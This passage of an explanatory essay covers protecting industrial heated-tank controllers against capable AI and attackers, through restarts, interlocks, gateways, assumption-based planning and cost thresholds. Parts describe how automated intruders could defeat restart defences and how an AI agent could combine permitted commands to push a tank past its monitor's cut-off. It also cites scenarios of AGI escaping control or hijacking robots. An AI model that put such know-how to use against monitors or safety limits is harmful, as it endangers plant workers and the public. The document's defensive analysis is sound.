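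Restarting the controller as a defense relies mainly on the premise that an intruder can't get back in quickly. Suppose the tank's PLC runs for 10 seconds and then takes 1 second to restart. An intruder who needs 9 seconds to break in again controls the heater for 1 second in every 11. An intruder who automates the attack and needs only 0.1 seconds controls it for 9.9 seconds in every 11, or 90 percent of the time. With the automated attack and no monitor, the tank would go from 80 to 95 °C in about 33 seconds, barely longer than without restarts.

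The new layout is supposed to prevent this by making the old attack fail. Whether it works depends on how fast the attacker can adapt, and more capable AI would help the attacker adapt faster. Mertoguno and colleagues describe YOLO as cheaper than BFT++ but less certain to work.

A stricter version combines restarts with a safety controller. As Al Maruf and colleagues describe it, the system disables all outside connections after each restart while the safety controller brings the process to a safe state. The system then sets the time of the next restart on a separate timer and reconnects. Because the timer accepts only one setting per cycle, an intruder who breaks in later can't postpone the restart.

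Restarts are less suitable for an AI that learns as it works. The current version of YOLO doesn't preserve the controller's state, so even the tank's PID controller would lose the running total of its errors. A model that had spent several weeks learning how scale affects the heater would lose much more, unless it stored that knowledge somewhere that survives a restart. But an intruder could tamper with the stored knowledge too.

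### Harm from permitted commands

A set of commands can be dangerous even if each one is allowed. The 93 °C cut-off, for example, is based on a full tank, which warms by at most 0.5 °C per second. Suppose an AI agent lowers the level by half because less liquid costs less to keep hot. If the agent then runs the heater at full power, the tank can warm by 1 °C per second. The monitor still acts at 93 °C, but the tank can reach 97 °C before the heating stops.

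Lowering the level and running the heater at full power are each allowed, and an agent could combine them without bad intentions. A narrow AI that controlled only the heater couldn't cause this problem, but a more general one that also controlled the level might find the combination while looking for savings.

The separate trip would still cut the power at 95 °C, but any allowance its designers made for delay would also be too small. At half level, the monitor would have to act at 91 °C to be safe. The owner could use that cut-off all the time, or have the monitor measure the level and adjust the cut-off to match.

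Mertoguno and colleagues describe operation segmentation, the method that stops a ship from dropping anchor while steaming, as a way to prevent commands or events that are hazardous together. At the tank, the PLC could refuse to open the drain in heating mode and refuse to heat in draining mode. It would also need to check the level before returning to heating mode, because otherwise the agent could drain the tank first and heat it afterwards.

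This protection works against any controller, but only for combinations of commands that someone has anticipated. A plant with 50 commands has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three, before counting differences in order and timing. Some harm also takes a long time to appear. If an agent moved the setpoint between 70 and 84 °C every few minutes, no single change would be dangerous, but repeated expansion and contraction could eventually crack a weld. The owner could limit the number of changes per day, but only if she had anticipated the problem.

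Owners could use capable AI to search for such combinations in a simulator before an attacker does. But if the simulator only models a full tank, the search would miss the problem that occurs when the tank is half full.

A monitor at one plant also can't detect harm that arises only from many plants acting at once. If 5,000 tanks with 100-kilowatt heaters used the same supplier of AI control and every heater switched on together, electricity demand would jump by 500 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. Every tank could stay below 93 °C while the extra demand strained the grid.

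A grid operator might see the jump, but perhaps too late to prevent a power cut. A random delay of up to ten minutes before each heater switches to full power would protect the grid better. If the local PLC chose the delay and the AI couldn't override it, demand would rise by less than 1 megawatt per second on average. The supplier's AI could still cause a smaller or slower rise, but grid operators would have more time to respond.

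### Which protections need AI to stay narrow

The table sorts the protections by whether they would still work if a general AI ran the process or helped an attacker.

| Protection | Does it need AI to stay narrow? | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Heater too weak to warm a full tank past the limit | No | New equipment or less liquid in the tank |
| Separate trip | No | A hazard it doesn't measure, or a false reading |
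| Simplex or a barrier condition on separate hardware | No | Missing limits, false readings or access to the monitor |
| Safe-visor | No | A poor model of the process |
| Lists of commands for each mode | No | A harmful combination that nobody listed |
| BFT++ | Partly | Attacks that work on every copy, or valid but harmful commands |
| Regular restarts | Partly | An attacker who gets back in quickly |
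| Checks for unusual timing or behaviour | Yes | A general controller whose normal behaviour varies |
| Reliance on attackers' lack of skill | Yes | AI that supplies the skill |

The limit in the first row is the hardest for software to defeat. If the tank loses heat at 94 °C as fast as the heater can supply it, no command can make a full tank hotter. However, the tank heats slowly, which may be unacceptable in production.

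A "no" in the table means the protection doesn't depend on the controller being simple or the attacker being unskilled. The protection can still fail if the owner has made a mistake, and a general AI would be more likely to find that mistake. The half-full tank would defeat the 93 °C cut-off even if the hardware and software worked perfectly.

BFT++ and regular restarts would still work if a general model wrote the PLC's program, because they don't depend on who wrote it. But they do rely on attackers having only narrow AI, and would become less effective if attackers could use AI to adapt their methods within seconds.

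Behaviour checks can remain useful when a general model chooses setpoints, if the owner applies them to the PLC below the model. The model may behave unpredictably, but the PLC does not. A monitor can check the PLC's timing and compare its commands with the PID calculation, whatever setpoint the model chooses. The owner loses that check if she replaces the PLC with the model.

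## Planning security when the arrival date is uncertain

The tank's owner has to order equipment now, and she can't safely design around any forecast date for AGI. Most of her decisions don't depend on the date. Separate safety equipment, restricted access and staff who can run the plant by hand are worth having whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2060. The date matters mainly for protections that are cheap to build into a new plant and expensive to add later, and she can weigh their cost against the chance of needing them.

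### Assumption-based planning

The US research organisation RAND developed a method for such problems around the end of the Cold War, when the US Army could no longer plan for a single likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, begin with an existing plan and examine what it takes for granted. Their method has five steps:

1. List the important assumptions. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
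2. Find the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could break within the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption is weakening.
4. Define shaping actions, which usually try to keep an assumption true.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of a dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, reserving a table is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbour's car in case your own breaks down is a hedge.

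The 1993 report also gives the example of Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field that would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. Its planners saw that prices could collapse if the Soviet Union opened up and European countries dropped their informal limit on Soviet gas. They chose the rise of certain reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev, as a signpost. As hedges, Shell cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

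This is one success story, and Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works. They also found that the method worked badly on a list of Army purchases with no budget limit, because many assumptions become visible only when planners have to choose between options. The tank's owner should therefore apply the method to a priced design before she places the order.

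### Testing the late-arrival assumption

Suppose the owner plans to install her PLCs in 2026, keep them until 2041 and treat all AI as narrow. That plan depends on the five claims about AGI's existence, capability, connection, effect on design and use by attackers. Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking assumptions roughly by their importance times their chance of failing. The claim about attackers should come first, because intruders already use general-purpose models and a successful attack could stop production.

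She can influence whether some of these claims come true. She can't change when AGI arrives, so she can only hedge against an early date. But she has considerable control over whether anyone connects an AGI to her tanks. For example, a supply contract that forbids new AI features without her consent would be a shaping action.

Five assumptions can fail in 31 combinations. Dewar and colleagues recommend studying each failure separately and adding a combination only when it clearly has effects of its own. One combination is worth adding here. If a general model has write access and an intruder steals its password, the intruder gets both a skilled assistant and a permitted route to the heaters.

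Dewar and colleagues also give a test for deciding which actions to take early. An action can wait if a warning will come in time to complete it, or if the organisation can complete it quickly after the assumption fails. Otherwise, planners should consider taking it now.

Disconnecting the plant from the internet takes minutes, so the owner can wait for a warning sign before doing it. But suppose new safety equipment takes 18 months to design and install, and the control software supplier gives only three months' notice before adding a general AI model. That notice would come too late, so the owner could buy the equipment now or negotiate a contract that requires two years' notice.

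### Other ways to plan without a date

The Foresight Institute, a US non-profit, held a workshop on AGI timelines in 2017. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann (2017) reports that estimates ranged from 0 to 80 years. The estimate of zero was partly due to unusual definitions, including one that already counts human civilisation as a superintelligence. Duettmann concludes that studying dangerous scenarios is more instructive than refining dates, and that safety work should remain useful across a wide range of dates. She adds that extra effort should go towards work that would help if AGI came soon, because there would be less time to do it.

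Although the paper is old, forecasters still disagree by decades, so its main argument still applies. But the tank's owner can't decide how much to spend from scenarios alone. She also needs at least rough probabilities, because she would spend very different amounts on a scenario with a 1 percent chance and one with a 40 percent chance.

In robust decision making, another method associated with RAND, analysts test plans against many possible futures and look for a plan that performs acceptably in most of them. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes its use in choosing a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) applies robust decision methods to security policy. At the factory, engineers could test a design against thousands of combinations of arrival date, retrofit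 cost and attack rate, but they would need a model of how attacks cause damage, which few plants have.

Dutch water planners have used a method called adaptive pathways for flood protection. It sets out a sequence of measures and the conditions for moving from one to the next. The method suits plants because refits are convenient times to change measures. The owner could start with assumption-based planning, because it needs less data than robust decision making, and then arrange her measures as a pathway.

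### Three arrival cases for one plant

Suppose the factory is building a line of ten heated tanks in 2026, which it will refit at the end of 2031 and retire in 2041. An AGI controller "arrives" when a supplier can offer an AGI that chooses setpoints or runs equipment. In the early case this happens before the refit, in the middle case between the refit and retirement, and in the late case after retirement. If AGI could do this work as soon as it existed, the panel's forecasts would imply a chance of about 8 percent for the early case, 16 percent for the middle case and 76 percent for the late case.

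Each tank has a PLC and a separate trip at 95 °C. The owner is also considering an independent interlock, a device that blocks dangerous combinations of commands. It would have its own level and temperature sensors and could, for example, cut the heat earlier when a tank is half full. The table shows what she would want if she knew which case would occur.

| Part of the design | Same in all three cases | Late case | Middle case | Early case |
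|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access | PLCs reject setpoints above 85 °C outside cleaning mode; no AI can change a trip | Only narrow AI may adjust setpoints | A gateway for general AI at the refit | The gateway from the start |
| Independence of the monitor | A separate trip on every tank | Trips only | Interlock at the refit | Interlock from the start |
| Manual operation | Local controls and a yearly drill | An 8-hour drill | A 48-hour drill after the refit | A 48-hour drill from the start |
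| Update paths | PLCs and trips accept changes only by cable | Updates at planned stops | The supplier needs consent to add general AI | Trial runs for every new AI version |
| Agent identity | A separate account for every person and program | Fixed permissions for narrow AI | A login system that can later handle agents | Short-lived credentials and a named person responsible for each agent |
| Spare capacity | Room for ordinary repairs | Nothing more | Space, power and cable routes for the interlock | Room to replace the gateway and interlock |

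The gateway is a small separate computer between the general model and the PLCs. It checks each setpoint, limits the number of changes per day and records who asked for them. Mike Carr of Xona Systems, which sells access controls for industrial equipment, recommends in Food Engineering that owners isolate AI from production equipment and have a person approve its changes. The gateway could pass small routine requests and hold unusual ones for a person to approve, so operators don't have to approve a change every hour.

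Manual operation requires practice. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills staff need during an outage. They suggest training staff to check AI output by other means, such as vibration readings, voltage or their own senses. In a drill at the factory, an operator might have to notice that the screen shows 80 °C while a handheld thermometer reads 90 °C. The drill should also include a night shift, when fewer experienced people are likely to be present.

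Updating by cable makes a remote attack harder but slows security fixes. In POWER, a magazine for the electricity industry, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy argues that operators must test and install patches faster. He also expects more unsupported software as suppliers stop maintaining old versions. If an engineer needs half an hour per tank, the cable adds five hours of work across the ten tanks. That delay is small for a plant that may wait weeks for a planned shutdown, but updating by cable could seriously delay fixes for a utility with thousands of remote sites.

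An agent also needs its own identity. If it uses an operator's account, investigators can't easily tell which of them changed a setpoint. The Food Engineering article *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies from five countries warn about excessive privileges and unclear accountability, and recommend introducing agents in stages. The article also cites an IBM study in which 13 percent of organisations reported breaches of their AI models or applications. Of those, 97 percent lacked proper access controls. The breaches were in business systems, so they are only indirect evidence about plants.

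ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes the US National Security Agency's advice to assume that an intruder may already be inside the network and to keep verifying users, devices and communications. These checks could stop a stolen password from working on an unfamiliar computer, but they wouldn't stop a properly identified agent from choosing a bad setpoint, so the PLC needs its own limits.

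The owner can build only one plant, so she should build everything in the "same in all three cases" column rather than plan for a single case. She should then add the parts of the other cases that would be hard to obtain later, such as the consent clause and the cable routes. Credentials for agents can wait until she has an agent, provided the login system can support them.

### Whether to build the interlock now

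In this invented example, the interlock costs $0.4 million during construction or $3 million as a retrofit. The difference comes from new cables, lost production and repeated tests. Ignoring discounting and any losses before the retrofit, building it now is cheaper if:

chance of needing it × $3 million > $0.4 million

The threshold is 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 13 percent. Three complications can change it. A later retrofit costs less in today's money because the owner can invest the money in the meantime. Waiting also exposes her to losses between the moment she needs the interlock and the moment it works. Finally, an interlock from 2026 might be obsolete by the time she needs it, perhaps because the factory has changed its product. With these included:

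threshold = *C* × (1 + *r*)^*t* ÷ ((1 − *q*) × (*R* + *L*))

*C* is the cost of adding the interlock now, *R* is the cost of retrofitting it later, and *L* is the expected loss before the retrofit is ready. The need arises after *t* years, *r* is the yearly discount rate, and *q* is the chance that the early interlock is obsolete by then.

| Assumption | Chance of need above which building now is cheaper |
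|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 13% |
| Need arises after 10 years, with a 5% discount rate | 22% |
| Expected loss of $2 million before the retrofit is ready | 8% |
| 30% chance of early obsolescence | 19% |
| All three complications | 19% |

An expected loss of $2 million could mean a 10 percent chance of a $20 million accident. In this example, the delay and the possible loss almost cancel out, so the combined threshold is close to the one for obsolescence alone. With a more dangerous process, the possible loss would outweigh the delay.

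The owner will need the interlock only if AGI exists, it is capable of control, and the owner connects it. The panel's figures imply about a 24 percent chance of AGI by 2041, which is above every threshold in the table. But if there is a 50 percent chance that AGI is capable of control and a 10 percent chance that this owner connects it, the chance of needing the interlock is about 1.2 percent, which alone wouldn't justify the cost.

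The planner must also include the chance that an intruder, or a general-purpose agent short of AGI, gains control of heat and liquid level together. If she already plans to buy such an agent, she will almost certainly need the interlock and should build it now. Her own plans can therefore matter much more to this decision than the date of AGI.

The two-way comparison leaves out a cheaper option. Suppose spending $50,000 on spare cabinet space, power and cable routes during construction reduces the cost of a later retrofit to $1.2 million. The next table gives the expected cost of each option, ignoring discounting, losses and obsolescence.

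| Chance of needing the interlock | Do nothing now | Prepare for a retrofit | Build it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.15 million | $0.11 million | $0.40 million |
| 20% | $0.60 million | $0.29 million | $0.40 million |
| 40% | $1.20 million | $0.53 million | $0.40 million |

Preparing is the cheapest option when the chance is between about 3 and 29 percent. Including the $2 million expected loss lowers the upper end to 11 percent, because preparation makes the retrofit cheaper but doesn't protect the tanks in the meantime. An owner who is unsure about AI but has a fairly forgiving process should usually prepare. If an accident could kill someone, she shouldn't decide on cost alone.

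### Signposts and responses

A signpost should be hard to misread and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues cite the Army's assumption that the United States would remain the world's main peacekeeper. A single United Nations intervention wouldn't show that this had changed, so planners would have to decide how many interventions would. One impressive video of an AI running a plant would be similarly ambiguous, especially if it came from the company selling the AI.

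The signposts below are proposals for the tank's factory. Their thresholds are judgements, and a refinery or a hospital would need different ones.

| Assumption | Measure | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is far off | The expert panel's implied chance of AGI by 2041 | It rises from about 24% to 40% | Recalculate the interlock decision and consider an earlier refit |
| General models can't run a process dependably | An independent trial at a working plant | 30,000 setpoint decisions in a row without a dangerous one | Decide on access rules before suppliers offer the product |
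| Nobody will connect one | Supplier notices and a yearly check of all software that can send commands | One general model with write access, or one system whose access nobody can explain | Block its commands until engineers have tested it and installed the interlock |
| Attackers can't cause physical harm with AI | Government incident reports | One confirmed case at a plant with similar equipment | Close remote access to the PLCs and check their programs |
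| Staff can take over | The yearly drill | Staff can't run the line safely for the planned time | Add no more automation until they pass |

The August 2026 campaign against Siemens PLCs was an earlier warning sign about attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports that the intruders' tools could read and change a controller's memory, settings and program, and that US agencies believe they were preparing for later attacks. Owners with exposed Siemens controllers should therefore act now rather than wait for an accident.

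Signposts can also lose their value. Under Goodhart's law, which Duettmann cites, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If suppliers knew that 30,000 safe decisions would open the market, they could choose an unusually easy plant for the trial. The trial should therefore include faults that the supplier doesn't know about in advance.

Small plants can't follow all this on their own. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to assign each signpost to whoever is best placed to watch it. A trade association could follow forecasts and incident reports for hundreds of factories, while each owner checks her own software and runs drills. Someone should also have the authority to carry out the response, so that a signpost leads to action and not just discussion.

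### National security and robots

RAND's more recent work on AGI deals mostly with threats to whole countries. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might:

- suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as the ability to disable an enemy's networks in a first strike
- shift the balance of military power more gradually
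- teach non-experts to develop dangerous weapons
- act independently, for example by escaping from its developer's control
- cause instability as countries and companies race to build it

Mitre recommends that governments prepare for contingencies such as loss of control or a Chinese lead, but does not say how to protect a particular plant. The tank's owner can do little about an arms race, but she can prepare for a sudden increase in attacks by deciding beforehand who may disconnect the plant and how it will run afterwards.

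Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) come closer to addressing plant design in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, also from RAND. They worry that a single software update could put millions of robots under an attacker's control. In their worst case, someone with AGI takes over vehicles, drones and other robots at the same time. They give the example of an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which machines carry explosives to fuel tanks while hijacked vehicles block the roads that emergency crews need.

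They recommend designing robots for safety, then adding security requirements, and restricting the most dangerous combinations of abilities by law. One option is to ban AGI from robot controllers and use narrow AI instead. Another is to allow software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. They also suggest stopping AGI from creating or downloading controllers without direct human supervision, which would cover an AGI that writes a robot's program and is then no longer involved.

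A ban on AGI controllers would be difficult to enforce because inspectors have no agreed test for whether a robot's software is an AGI. Vermeer and colleagues admit that manufacturers might obey the wording of a ban while avoiding its purpose, and that most restrictions would have some economic cost. Physical limits are easier to check because inspectors can measure a robot's speed or grip strength. A robot too weak to open the tank's drain valve can't open it, whatever software it runs.

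Vermeer and colleagues also recommend giving a robot only the computing power and other features it needs, so that an intruder has less to exploit. This conflicts with leaving spare capacity for retrofits. At the factory, an empty cabinet slot mostly resolves the conflict. It is a better choice than a powerful processor that sits idle until 2031, because an attacker can't run software on a computer that hasn't been installed.

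Their case for acting early is strongest for robots, whose designs and standards are still easy to change. The tanks are easy to change only until construction ends.

### Whether current standards are enough

Vermeer and colleagues think existing good practice for cyber-physical systems could control most robot risks if owners applied it properly. Some industrial specialists take a similar view of AI in plants. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, a maker of control equipment, argues in Food Engineering that AI doesn't fundamentally change how companies should manage security. Scott Reynolds, former president of the International Society of Automation, trusts the ISA/IEC 62443 standards to contain embedded AI.

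Sean Tufts of Claroty, a security company, is more cautious. He points out in the same article that the designers of older supervisory systems didn't plan for modern AI or outside connections, so owners need to check models, plug-ins and their suppliers as well. All three men have a stake in the answer, since Rockwell and Claroty sell to these plants and Reynolds led the society behind the standards.

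Tufts and Reynolds disagree less than it seems, since Tufts mainly adds checks on the AI and its suppliers to Reynolds's rules about network traffic. Neither the checks nor the rules can show whether an allowed command will overheat a half-full tank. Lauren Blocker, also of Rockwell, recommends looking for unexpected changes to settings, even from authenticated accounts. That would help the owner find a bad setpoint, but perhaps only after the PLC had acted on it.

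Current standards therefore cover much of the access problem, but owners still need limits based on the physical process. The standards are also difficult to apply to old equipment. Jamison (2026), in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*, reports that US agencies list legacy equipment, operational constraints and safety requirements among the main challenges. A plant whose controllers can't verify identities would gain more from a gateway in front of them than from a new rule they can't follow.

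### Paying for basic defences first

The most practical objection to planning for AGI is that it could take money from defences that plants need today. Evidence from late 2026 strongly supports this objection. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA has dealt with many incidents involving tools that use language models to automate attacks. CISA says these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change the methods or the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

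Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that CISA's advice includes removing equipment from the internet, fixing known flaws, using stronger logins, limiting permissions and segmenting networks. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Dragos similarly recommended network segmentation, strong authentication and better monitoring after AI-assisted attackers failed to reach the Monterrey water utility's control systems.

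Speed does change how owners should carry out this advice. MeriTalk cites research by the security company Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, another security company, says in the Help Net Security article that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to stop production takes an hour. The factory could let the operator on duty disconnect the outside network without asking a manager, since the PLCs would keep the tanks at their last setpoints.

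Roth also argues that obscurity no longer protects small organisations, because AI agents can examine targets that skilled people would have ignored. He recommends removing every connection, account and feature that nobody can justify. This suits plants because removing a connection often costs less than monitoring it for 15 years. It would also protect against an AGI, which couldn't use the remote connections that had been removed.

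The objection is right in some cases, as a hypothetical budget shows. Suppose $0.4 million of basic defences would cut the yearly chance of a $10 million intrusion from 4 to 2 percent. They would save an average of $0.2 million a year, or $3 million by 2041. Building the interlock now would also cost $0.4 million but, if there is a 20 percent chance of needing it, would save only $0.6 million in expected retrofit costs. The owner should therefore buy the basic defences first.

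Spending $50,000 on space and cable routes would save an expected $0.36 million in retrofit costs at the same 20 percent chance, nearly as much per dollar as the basic defences save. She also has to make these preparations during construction, whereas she could still divide the network or improve logins a year later. With $0.45 million to spend, she could afford both the basic defences and the preparations, and leave the interlock until the refit.
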